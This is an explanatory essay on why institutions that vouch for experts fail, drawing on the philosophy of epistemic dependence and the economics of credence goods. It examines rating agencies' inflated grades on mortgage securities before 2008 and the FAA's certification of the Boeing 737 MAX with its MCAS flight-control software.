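# When the institutions that vouch for experts fail: credit ratings, aircraft certification, drug review and the lessons for AI oversight

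## Why is it reasonable to trust experts one cannot check?

Hardly anyone who buys a bond, boards an aircraft or takes a prescription drug can tell whether it is sound. People rely on a rating agency to grade the bond, an aviation authority to certify the aircraft, a regulator to review the drug trials and an auditor to examine a company's accounts. Each is a checker, a person or body that assesses an expert or a firm for people who cannot do so themselves. Several checkers have failed badly since 2000, including the agencies that rated American mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis and the process that approved the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. Lawmakers now want checkers for the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. Whether that is a good idea depends partly on why anyone should trust a checker.

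### Relying on what others know

The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) starts with two of his own beliefs, that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He has evidence for neither. He could perhaps gather the evidence for any one such belief, but not for all of them, and he doubts that he has the mathematical ability to do so for relativity. He still thinks these beliefs are rational, because a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim. The layperson's reasons are evidence that the expert has carried out the inquiry the claim requires, not evidence for the claim itself. Hardwig holds that this is enough even if the layperson could not follow the expert's evidence when shown all of it.

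Hardwig argues mainly from the consequences of rejecting such trust. If only first-hand evidence could make a belief rational, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and its members would become less rational as the society learned more, which seems absurd. Kant's advice to think for oneself does not solve this, because a person who always followed it would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than one who deferred to experts. Experts also have to trust one another. Hardwig reproduces the first page of a particle physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

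Mizrahi asks in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* why an expert's judgement should count as evidence at all. Hardwig's answer is that people who have studied a question at length are less likely to be wrong about it, provided that settling the question requires sustained inquiry and that such inquiry does help to settle it. Some fields may not meet this condition. A profession can have examinations, titles and licences even if its members are not much better than anyone else at getting the answer right.

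A layperson can test an expert by asking other experts, but Hardwig points out that this only "extended and refined" the layperson's dependence. A checker is one of these other experts, so the public has to trust it much as it would otherwise have had to trust the original expert. Hardwig also allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, will not admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues. Such charges matter less among peers, who can test the argument itself and find the bias, but a layperson cannot do this and so has to consider the expert's motives.

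### Choosing between experts

Hardwig also described this trust as at least partly blind. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks a novice can often do better than that. He asks what could justify a novice, while she remains a novice, in believing one of two experts who contradict each other. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for her to try to settle the disputed question herself, because the experts' training gives them an advantage. Goldman has her assess the experts, using five kinds of evidence: the two experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third-party appraisals (including credentials), the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

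Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice deciding whom to trust, because she cannot judge most of the premises without knowing the field. If one expert can answer every objection and the other can answer none, that is some sign that the first knows more, though a well-coached witness can give the same impression.

Agreement among experts is trickier than it looks, and Goldman works it out with probabilities. Suppose expert X believes a hypothesis H. How far this should move the novice depends on a ratio:

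P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)

When a second expert, Y, concurs, the novice should multiply that ratio by another:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If a second expert simply copies the first, the second will agree whether the claim is true or false, so the agreement adds no evidence. Suppose each expert accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If a claim is initially as likely to be true as false, one expert's acceptance raises the odds that it is true to 4 to 1. Acceptance by a second expert who judged the claim independently raises them to 16 to 1, but adding one copyist, or a hundred, leaves them at 4 to 1. Partial or indirect copying can also weaken the evidence. Goldman points out that people in one field commonly take their views from the same third party. Credentials have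 a similar weakness, because they record the agreement of whoever awarded them.

An outsider can more easily see experts' interests. Goldman cites Mark Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who compared published studies of new cancer drugs and found that 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The gap does not prove that money biased anyone's judgement, since companies may choose to sponsor studies of drugs they already expect to do well, but a novice can still reasonably take it into account. She would find it much harder to detect a bias that a whole discipline shares.

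Goldman suspects that track records are the best evidence of the five. A novice can sometimes assess them without already knowing the right answers, because a claim that only experts can judge today may be one that anybody can judge later. In 2000 it took an astronomer to say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. Someone who keeps getting such things right must have some knowledge that others lack. In practice, however, novices may be unable to check track records. Jurors, for instance, have no chance to look up the past successes of the expert witnesses in front of them, and Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

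### Why markets alone do not solve the problem

Outsiders can judge an expert by track record only if they can see the outcomes, and buyers of many goods never do. Economists already distinguished goods that a buyer can judge before paying, such as clothes, from goods that he judges by using them, such as wine. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality does not become clear in normal use. Their example, quoted in *Contesting Fake News* (Rehsmann, Roussillon and Schweinzer, 2023), is the removal of an appendix. The operation was right if the appendix was diseased, but a patient who wakes up feeling well cannot tell whether it was. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) observes that the customer still worries after paying the bill.

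The threat of losing customers keeps sellers of ordinary goods fairly honest. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, analyse this mechanism on the assumption that no court will enforce contracts, which they think is most realistic for qualities like the taste of a hamburger. Diners who dislike a hamburger can go elsewhere. The threat is weaker for surgeons, because a patient who has lost a healthy appendix may not know the operation was unnecessary and may well recommend the surgeon.

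Experts are most tempted to cheat when they both diagnose the fault and sell the repair. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, treat this bundling as crucial. They model two competing repair shops, identical except for the length of their queues, and prove that no equilibrium is free of fraud. They also cite a finding from the Swiss canton of Ticino, where the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives did. This is only suggestive, since doctors' families may differ from others in more than what they know. Honest equilibria are possible in other models. Winand Emons, in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (1997), proves that they exist when customers can infer a seller's incentives from prices and market shares. So competition can keep experts honest, but only if buyers can make that inference.

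*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested this question in a laboratory experiment with 936 participants. Sellers posted prices for a cheap and an expensive treatment, and buyers decided whether to trade without knowing which they needed. The seller then learned the buyer's need, chose a treatment and charged for it. Buyers who needed the expensive treatment but got the cheap one received no benefit. The experimenters switched four features on and off: liability (the seller had to provide a treatment that worked), verifiability (the seller could charge only for the treatment provided), reputation (buyers could recognise sellers they had met before) and competition (buyers could choose among sellers).

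Liability made by far the largest difference. In the basic version of the market, without competition or reputation, sellers who faced no liability gave the cheap treatment to between 53% and 60% of the buyers who needed the expensive one. The market realised less than a fifth of the possible gains from trade, and buyers would have done better on average by staying out of it. With liability, it realised more than four fifths. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but neither competition nor reputation improved efficiency much. In the basic market without liability, between 16% and 27% of sellers were honest throughout, even though nothing forced them to be.

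This experiment is only limited evidence that reputation has a weak effect, because buyers remembered only their own dealings with a seller, whereas a rating agency or an audit firm has a public reputation. Sellers in the experiment also could not break the liability rule, but real liability requires someone to discover the bad treatment and prove it.

### What makes a checker worth trusting

When the same seller diagnoses a problem and sells the repair, one remedy is to buy the diagnosis from someone else. A private checker sells only a judgement. Its customers cannot verify that judgement, so the checker stakes its reputation on it. John Coffee, in *Understanding Enron*, calls auditors, securities analysts and similar professionals reputational intermediaries, who "pledge their reputational capital" to vouch for information. In theory, no single client pays enough to make a false verdict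 worthwhile, because exposure would lose the checker all its other clients. Philip Laskawy, a former global chairman of the audit firm Ernst & Young, made a similar argument to Knowledge at Wharton in *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms*. He said partners would generally never approve something improper for a large fee, because the firm's reputation was "too important".

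The weak point of this theory is that a checker's verdict is itself a credence good. Investors who rely on an audit cannot judge for themselves whether it was done well. Reputation restrains the checker only if its errors come to light and the resulting loss exceeds what it earned by making them.

A checker deserves trust, then, when four conditions hold:

- it has the competence to judge;
- it has access to the facts;
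- it gains nothing from a false verdict;
- its errors are found and cost it something.

Goldman compares experts to eyewitnesses. A juror wants to know whether a witness could see well enough, which corresponds to competence, and whether she was there, which corresponds to access. The condition about gain covers Hardwig's grounds for refusing deference. The condition about errors combines Goldman's track records with liability, which mattered so much in the laboratory. A layperson can confirm some of these four conditions more easily than others. For example, finding out who pays an inspector takes much less expertise than judging whether he is competent.

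A used-car buyer who knows nothing about gearboxes may still be right to trust a mechanic who inspects cars for buyers but neither sells nor repairs them. She has the training, and she has the car on a lift for an hour. The buyer pays her the same fee whether she passes or fails the car, and she gains no repair work by failing it. If she passes a car with a worn-out gearbox, the buyer will know within weeks, and her written terms oblige her to pay for a fault she should have caught. If she fails a good car, the seller has a strong reason to get a second inspection and prove her wrong.

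### Three arrangements and six ways to fail

Large institutions are seldom set up this way. Under issuer-pays rating, the seller of a bond, not its buyer, pays the agency that grades it. This is one form of auditee-pays, an arrangement in which the party being examined pays the checker and usually chooses it. Company audits also work this way.

In delegated certification, a regulator authorises a manufacturer's own staff to decide on its behalf whether a product meets the rules. These staff know the design intimately, but their employer wants to sell the product.

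In fee-funded regulation, a public body still does the checking, but the firms under review help pay for it. Drug makers, for example, pay user fees that fund the regulator's review of their applications.

All three depart from the used-car case, which does not yet show that they fail. Laskawy's defence of auditors amounts to a claim that fear of exposure can outweigh the pull of the fee, and economists have built formal models of when it does. Nor need a failure involve regulatory capture, in which an industry by its own efforts steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, since a checker may simply lack the means to do its work. There are six patterns by which one or more of the four conditions could give way:

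1. **The checked party chooses or pays the checker.** Leniency then wins business, and the checker does gain from a false verdict.
2. **The checker depends on the checked party's knowledge.** It sees the facts the firm shows it and may not have the skill to notice what is missing.
3. **Deadlines or commercial pressure shape the review.** Competence and access are of little use to a checker without the time to apply them, or with a reason to finish early.
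4. **Rules make the approval valuable whether or not it is accurate.** Where the law demands a certificate, firms will go on buying certificates from a checker with a poor record, so its errors cost it little.
5. **Errors surface late and are shared by all checkers.** Checkers who use the same data and the same methods resemble Goldman's copyists: their agreement adds little, and when they turn out to be wrong none of them looks worse than its rivals.
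6. **The checker suffers little when wrong.** Even an error that everyone can see will not discipline a checker whose penalty is smaller than the fees it collected along the way.

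## Why did rating agencies give top grades to mortgage securities that failed?

Before 2007 the two largest American rating agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), gave thousands of securities built from home loans their highest grade, AAA, which is meant for debts with almost no chance of default. In July 2007 the agencies began downgrading these securities. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that they later cut the vast majority to junk, meaning below investment grade. It judged that the mass downgrades that July did perhaps more than any other event to set off the financial crisis.

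The agencies did much better with ordinary corporate bonds. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, used Moody's records to compare these bonds with structured products, which include mortgage securities. In 2007 Moody's cut the ratings of 11% of the corporate bonds and 7% of the structured products, but the average cut was 1.4 steps on the rating scale for the bonds and 4.7 for the structured products. In the first nine months of 2008 the averages were 2.2 and 5.6 steps, and nearly a third of that year's cuts to structured products were to securities rated AAA. Issuers paid for both kinds of rating, so the payment arrangement alone cannot explain why the ratings of structured products did so much worse.

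### How risky loans became AAA securities

To make a mortgage security, a bank pools many home loans and sells investors claims on the borrowers' payments. It divides the claims into layers, called tranches, which absorb losses from the bottom up. Investors in the top layer lose nothing until defaults have wiped out every layer beneath them, so their claim can be far safer than the average loan in the pool. Benmelech and Dlugosz report that issuers typically structured 70% to 85% of a deal as AAA, whatever the pool contained.

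The safety of the top, or senior, layer depends on whether the loans fail together. Suppose a pool has two loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the senior layer loses money only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the chance that both default is 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the loans always default together, the chance is 10%, and the layering does nothing to protect the senior investor. In between, the chance is 1% + 9% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two defaults. A rater who knew the risk of each loan exactly could still misjudge the senior layer's risk by a factor of ten by getting the correlation wrong.

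A shared cause alone can produce such a correlation. Suppose a housing slump has a 10% chance of happening, and each bond has a 55% chance of default in a slump and a 5% chance otherwise. Each bond's overall chance of default is still 10%, but ρ is now 0.25 and the senior layer fails 3.25% of the time. Benmelech and Dlugosz describe the general form of this model, in which the default probability varies with the state of the economy. Adding more loans does not remove the danger. A thousand independent loans with a 10% default risk would almost never produce 200 defaults, but a thousand loans exposed to this slump would produce about 550 whenever it came.

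Banks then repeated the process. They bought layers of existing mortgage securities, pooled them and cut the pool into layers again, creating collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Suppose a new deal pools the senior layers of two of the two-bond pools, and its own senior layer loses only if both of them fail, which requires all four bonds to default:

| How the defaults are linked | Chance that the first senior layer fails | Chance that the repackaged senior layer fails |
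|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 0.01% |
| Shared risk of a slump | 3.25% | 0.92% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% |

A rating agency that wrongly assumed mortgage defaults were independent would understate the risk of the first senior layer by a factor of about 3 and the risk of the repackaged senior layer by a factor of about 90.

Real CDOs looked more diversified than this, but most of their holdings depended on housing. Benmelech and Dlugosz examined 534 CDOs that were built from other structured securities and issued between 2005 and 2007. The average one held about 150 securities. On average, 70% of its holdings were securities backed by home mortgages and home equity loans, and another 19% were pieces of other CDOs that were themselves concentrated in housing. About three quarters of the holdings dated from 2005 and 2006. Many of these CDOs drew on middle layers graded around BBB,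 the lowest band of investment grade. Such layers are safe in normal times and fail in a slump, so pooling them together gives little protection. By February 2009 financial institutions had written off $520 billion, of which $218 billion came from CDOs of this type.

### Who paid for ratings, and who had to use them

Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, trace the credit rating business to John Moody, who began rating corporate bonds in 1909 and, like the rivals who followed him, sold the ratings to investors. In the 1970s, the agencies began charging the firms they rated instead, a model known as issuer-pays. One common explanation is that photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying for them. Cole and Cooley think it was just as important that more companies were borrowing on the bond market and that small and new ones found it hard to get a rating unless they bought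 it themselves.

When issuers pay for ratings, an agency can lose a client by being strict, and in structured products a single client mattered a great deal. *Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) describes a market in which a few issuers dealt repeatedly with the same three agencies. The Royal Bank of Scotland alone brought S&P securities worth $164 billion between 1999 and 2011. An agency typically collected its fee only if it issued the rating, though it sometimes received a smaller fee for abandoned work. Eric Kolchinsky, who had led a Moody's team that rated CDOs in the United States, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had managed to refuse just one questionable deal. The banker took that deal to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

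Buyers also had reasons to want high grades that had little to do with accuracy. In 1931 American bank regulators began to use ratings in their rules, letting banks carry bonds graded BBB or better at book value but making them mark weaker bonds to market prices. From 1936 banks could hold a bond only if at least two agencies had rated it investment grade. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, officially recognized a few agencies, initially Moody's, S&P and Fitch, and tied brokers' capital requirements to those agencies' ratings. Similar rules later covered pension funds, savings banks and money market funds. Efing and Hau cite a count of at least 44 SEC rules that used ratings in June 2008.

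The law professor Frank Partnoy said the agencies sold a regulatory licence, because a high enough grade gave an issuer access to regulated investors whether or not the grade was accurate. This licence was especially valuable for CDOs. In an example from Benmelech and Dlugosz, an investor whose rules forbid buying loans graded B, well below investment grade, may still buy the AAA layer of a pool made up entirely of such loans. CDO securities also paid more interest than corporate bonds with the same grade. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that legal requirements tied to ratings put pressure on the agencies to inflate them.

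### What the agencies added to their own models

To rate a CDO, an agency estimates how likely the assets in the pool are to default and how closely their defaults are linked, then models the pool's losses. It uses the results to calculate how large the top layer can be without exceeding the default risk allowed for AAA. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) uses this information from one of the three big agencies for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. It compares the AAA layer that the agency's model supported with the one the agency approved.

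The agency's model was fairly standard. Griffin and Tang ran a simple simulation on the same deals, and its AAA shares had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's. The AAA shares the agency approved had a correlation of only 0.49 with the model's. The agency approved a larger AAA layer than its model produced in 84% of deals, and on average it added 12.1% of the deal to that layer. In the fifth of deals with the smallest model-based AAA layers, it raised the AAA share from 42.6% to 69.4%. In the fifth with the largest, it added essentially nothing.

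An upward adjustment may be justified, since an analyst may know something about a deal that the model leaves out. Griffin and Tang considered such reasons, including the experience of the CDO's manager and any insurance against losses, but these did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also had more downgrades up to July 2009, which makes it unlikely that analysts had found strengths the model missed.

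The agency was also lax about what counted as AAA. Before April 2007, only 1.4% of the AAA layers met its own published limit on default risk for that grade, and more than nine in ten met only the limit for AA. This affected the size of the layers less than the adjustments did. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its limits, the AAA layers would have been rated BBB on average and been worth about $86 billion less across the 916 deals.

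### Shopping or catering?

An issuer can also get an inflated rating through ratings shopping, in which it asks several agencies for an opinion and publishes only the most favourable. Even if every agency gives its honest view, the published ratings will be too high on average, because investors never see the low ones. Until the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, an issuer could pay a small fee to break its contract with an agency and keep an unwanted rating private.

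If issuers shop for ratings, a security with only one rating is more likely to be one that other agencies would have marked down, so it should do worse later. Benmelech and Dlugosz tested this on 30,499 securities held by the 534 CDOs in their sample, comparing each security's rating at issue with its rating in January 2008. After they controlled for differences in age and type, securities with a single rating were 6 to 7.5 percentage points more likely to be downgraded, and those that only S&P had rated did worst. The raw figures, which don't account for these differences, show the opposite pattern, with Moody's, S&P or Fitch having downgraded 13% of the securities with one rating, 16% of those with two and 22% of those with three.

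So some issuers probably shopped for ratings. But only about 6% of the securities had a single rating, while 86% had two or three, and Benmelech and Dlugosz doubt that shopping caused the collapse. Their data end before most of the 2008 downgrades.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) contrasts shopping, in which an issuer picks the agency offering the best rating, with catering, in which an agency relaxes its own standards to avoid losing the deal to a rival. Among 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, about 85% of the AAA-rated capital graded by Moody's or S&P was rated by both. Securities with AAA ratings from both agencies defaulted more often than those with an AAA rating from only one. If shopping were the main problem, the securities with two AAA ratings should have been safer. Investors evidently thought they were, because they accepted lower interest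 on them.

Griffin and colleagues had the assumptions that Moody's and S&P each used in their models for 716 of the CDOs. The agencies' estimates of default probability for the same deal differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of default correlation by 57%. When Griffin and colleagues put both sets of assumptions through a common model, the resulting AAA layers differed in size by about 10%. Yet the agencies nearly always approved the same AAA layer, because they adjusted towards each other. When Moody's assumptions allowed an AAA layer 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P approved a layer about 7% larger than its own model allowed. In the reverse case, Moody's approved a layer about 3.5% above its own model's.

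The agencies did not discuss their assumptions with each other, but a banker negotiating with both could tell one what the other would accept. Griffin and colleagues found that the adjustments predicted later downgrades by both agencies, and that the agency that had originally thought a deal's assets riskier also tended to cut its rating further. Both findings suggest that the first, stricter assessment was better, though Griffin and colleagues allow that S&P may sometimes have made adjustments because Moody's had noticed something real that neither model captured.

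Investors in these CDOs paid extra for a second AAA rating, but the second agency had often raised its figure to match the first agency's. The second rating therefore added much less than it seemed to, like the agreement of Goldman's copyists.

### Bigger clients and inside accounts

If agencies were trying to keep business, they should have given their biggest clients the most generous ratings. Efing and Hau tested this on 672 deals from 1999 to 2011, 620 of them European, rated by Moody's, S&P or Fitch. For each deal, they combined the ratings of all its layers into one number, the interest premium that investors would normally demand for such ratings. They measured how much business the issuer gave the agency in the twelve months around the deal, and controlled for late payments in the loan pool, insurance and other signs of risk.

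Efing and Hau found that the same issuer got better ratings from the agencies to which it gave more work. They compared ratings within each issuer because a big bank might get better ratings simply by being better at putting deals together. When an issuer's business with an agency was larger by one standard deviation, a common measure of variation, the premium implied by that agency's ratings was about 41% lower. This was a modest difference, roughly 0.04 percentage points of interest on an average deal. The effect was larger for complicated deals and in the boom years of 2004 to 2006, and it appeared at all three agencies.

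The result does not show whether the agency favoured its best clients or issuers sent more work to the agency that was already treating them well. Either would be a consequence of letting issuers choose who rates them. It is harder to argue that the favoured clients had safer deals. In a larger set of Moody's ratings, the biggest tenth of clients needed to set aside only 26% of a deal as layers below AAA, against an average of 33% for all clients, although more of the loans in their pools were already behind on payments.

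Documents from inside the agencies are consistent with this account. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations blamed the inaccurate ratings on the drive for market share, pressure from investment banks, inaccurate models and too few staff. In an October 2007 email uncovered by the subcommittee, the chief risk officer of Moody's warned its chief executive that bankers' constant pitching could "color credit judgment, sometimes improving it, other times degrading it", the Center for Public Integrity reported. A 2004 S&P memorandum said that managers responsible for commercial relations with clients should be consulted in discussions of rating criteria, according to a US Justice Department filing quoted by Efing and Hau. *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted* (Lynch, 2009) quotes a manager in a CDO rating group who hoped in December 2006 that everyone would be "wealthy and retired by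 the time this house of cards falters".

Messages like these show that some senior staff saw the danger, but not how many did. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that the SEC had found no evidence of S&P compromising its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang, who criticize the agencies' methods, accept that the direct evidence of mishandling was mostly a few embarrassing emails out of more than two million that the SEC examined. The statistical studies are therefore better evidence than the emails of how widespread the problem was.

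### Was it an honest mistake?

Sharma also said that virtually no one had anticipated the collapse, and some evidence supports this. Many of the riskier loans were of new kinds that had never been through a nationwide fall in house prices, so their records gave little idea of how many would fail together. The banks that created the securities also lost heavily on them, which suggests that not everyone in the business knew the ratings were false. Citigroup wrote off $34 billion on CDOs built from structured securities, and Merrill Lynch wrote off $26 billion.

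But the weakness in the models was already known. In January 2003 the risk specialists Donald van Deventer and Kenji Imai, whom Benmelech and Dlugosz quote, warned that the models ignored how an economic shock raises many borrowers' default risk at once. A similar failure had also occurred in 2002 and 2003, when Moody's had to downgrade many CDOs built from risky corporate bonds after a recession hit the companies behind them. The average downgrade of structured products in those years was about three steps, but the market was much smaller and the damage did not spread as it later did.

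The studies found that the agencies' adjustments leaned strongly upward and, in separate samples, that they depended on what a rival allowed and on how much work a client brought. If the agencies had only been making honest mistakes, some adjustments should have been too harsh and others too generous, and the mistakes should not have depended on rivals or clients.

Rating inflation alone does not explain the collapse either, so the models must have been badly wrong as well. Griffin and Tang estimate that an agency following its own rules would have given the AAA layers BBB on average. BBB is still investment grade, and securities that deserved it should seldom have failed, yet Moody's and S&P eventually cut most of their AAA mortgage ratings to junk.

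The two causes are hard to separate, because an agency with a lenient model wins more business and has less reason to look for the flaw. When S&P rated CDOs backed by corporate debt, it assumed no correlation between companies in different industries. Analysts at the bank Wachovia wrote in 2005 that this generous assumption made S&P's large share of that market unsurprising. That December, S&P updated its criteria and put securities from 18 deals on watch for a possible rating change. No other agency had rated 14 of those deals. This could have happened without anyone at S&P lying, because issuers only had to notice which model was easiest to satisfy.

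### Is the focus on issuer-pays a distraction?

Cole and Cooley argued in 2014 that much of the regulatory concern with who pays for ratings was "a distraction", and that writing ratings into law did more harm. Cooley disclosed that he had served on the board of managers of S&P's ratings business and still consulted for the company. Those ties are a reason to examine the argument closely, and readers who know the mathematics can check the model it rests on.

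The model shows how reputation can keep an agency honest. Let *c* be the fee for a rating, *e* the cost of doing the work properly, and β the value today of a dollar that the agency will earn next period. An honest agency earns *c* − *e* on each rating in every period, which is worth (*c* − *e*) ÷ (1 − β) in total. A dishonest one skips the work, issues grades at random and keeps the whole fee, but only once, because investors discover the truth at the end of the period and stop trusting it. Honesty pays if

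(*c* − *e*) ÷ (1 − β) > *c*, which simplifies to β*c* > *e*.

With a fee of $100, a cost of $60 and β of 0.9, the left side is $90, so the agency does the work. The condition is the same whether the issuer or the investor pays the fee.

The result depends heavily on how soon investors discover that an agency is grading at random. CDOs typically ran for five to seven years. If discovery took five periods, the dishonest agency would collect five rounds of fees before losing its customers, and the condition would become β⁵*c* > *e*. With the same figures, the left side falls to $59, just below the cost of the work, so cheating pays. The model therefore gives investors much more reason to trust corporate bond ratings, which they can compare with a long public record, than ratings of new and complicated securities.

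Cole and Cooley argue that regulation can also weaken the demand for accurate ratings. Suppose the law lets certain investors buy only the safest class of assets, but some of them want to take more risk for a higher return. An agency that puts riskier assets in the safest class lets them do this, so they may prefer its ratings to accurate ones. This could happen even if investors paid for the ratings. Meanwhile, the supply of safe assets was shrinking. The number of American companies with an AAA rating fell from 60 in 1980 to four by 2014, and Cole and Cooley think the demand for substitutes helped to create the market in mortgage securities.

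Regulation probably explains much of the demand for highly rated securities, but it explains less well why so many of them had to be AAA. Benmelech and Dlugosz note that money market funds, for example, could also hold securities with somewhat lower grades, yet issuers created few AA layers. They suspect that many investors saw AAA as riskless and everything else as risky. Regulation also cannot explain Efing and Hau's finding, since the rules gave no special treatment to an agency's biggest clients.

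In the revised version of their paper, *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (2023), Cole and Cooley no longer call the concern with issuer-pays a distraction. They now accept that issuer-pays makes published ratings less informative unless issuers have to disclose every rating they buy, though they still think regulation is the more likely cause of the distortion. The evidence fits a combination of the two better than either cause alone. The rules helped to create customers for inflated grades, and issuer-pays gave the agencies a reason to supply them.

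The agencies also lost less afterwards than the theory of reputation would predict. Cole and Cooley observe that the agencies seem to have lost their reputation only for rating mortgage securities, a market that had rapidly shrunk anyway. The agencies kept rating corporate and government bonds, where their record was better and many investors still needed a rating to satisfy the rules.

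## How did the 737 MAX pass certification with a dangerous flight-control system?

The rating agencies were private firms that depended on the issuers they graded. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft in the United States, is a public body that can ground any airliner. It approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

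Before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing engineers had asked about the flight-control system's reliance on one sensor and its repeated activation. The most detailed account of what happened to their questions is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records and holding two dozen official interviews.

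### What the software did

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the existing 737. The 737 sits too close to the ground for the new engines to fit in the old position. Engineers mounted them further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft flew. When the nose was already high, engine thrust could push it higher, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In a steep turn that the FAA requires as a test, the control column also went slack when it should have kept resisting the pilot's pull.

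Boeing first considered fitting small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem. It then added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) grew too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down.

The MAX has two sensors that measure this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. If a sensor gave a falsely high reading on one flight in a million, MCAS would misfire on one flight in a million. If MCAS had acted only when both sensors agreed, it would have misfired on one flight in a trillion, assuming the sensors failed independently.

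Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for an Air Force refuelling tanker. The tanker's version took readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power. A pilot could override it by pulling back on the stick. On the MAX, the software could activate repeatedly, and to stop it pilots had to cut electrical power to the stabiliser with two switches.

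The MAX's version of MCAS also started out with narrow limits. It worked only at higher speeds, in conditions that airline flights rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing's test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original. The House committee found that Boeing did not then reanalyse what would happen if a sensor failed.

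On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the two switches. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next day another crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing 189 people.

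On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The plane crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

### Amending a certificate from 1967

A new aircraft design needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of the design. A manufacturer that modifies an approved design can instead ask the FAA to amend the existing certificate. The FAA may agree unless the changes are so extensive that it must investigate substantially the whole design again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021). The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative.

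Changes to an already certified design must generally meet current rules, but the FAA can make exceptions. It allowed Boeing to leave out a modern crew-alerting system, which shows pilots what has failed and helps them decide what to deal with first. Such systems have been common on new designs since 1982. Boeing argued that adding one to the MAX would be impractical and too expensive. The omission may have mattered, because a failed sensor set off several apparently unrelated warnings at once.

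Boeing also had a financial reason to play down anything new. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. Under its contract with Southwest Airlines, it would have had to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA had required that training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order, so at least $200 million depended on the FAA's decision.

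In June 2013 a group of Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. They noted in their minutes that there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised that MCAS was new. A Boeing engineer authorised to act for the FAA approved the plan.

Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and had called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing sometimes did so, and that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. But the Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA engineers did not examine MCAS in detail because Boeing had presented it as a modification that would activate only in limited conditions. The FAA's file on the MAX held 88 issue papers on particular features of the aircraft, none of them specifically about MCAS.

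### The assumption that pilots would react in four seconds

Boeing justified using one sensor for MCAS by assuming that pilots would treat a misfire like a familiar fault, a runaway stabiliser, and correct it within four seconds. In a safety assessment, engineers rate each possible failure by its consequences, and the rating determines how much protection the system needs. Under FAA guidance, no single failure should lead to a catastrophe, defined as an event expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. One sensor would not have been enough if Boeing had rated an MCAS misfire as catastrophic, but its assumption about pilots led it to choose a lower rating.

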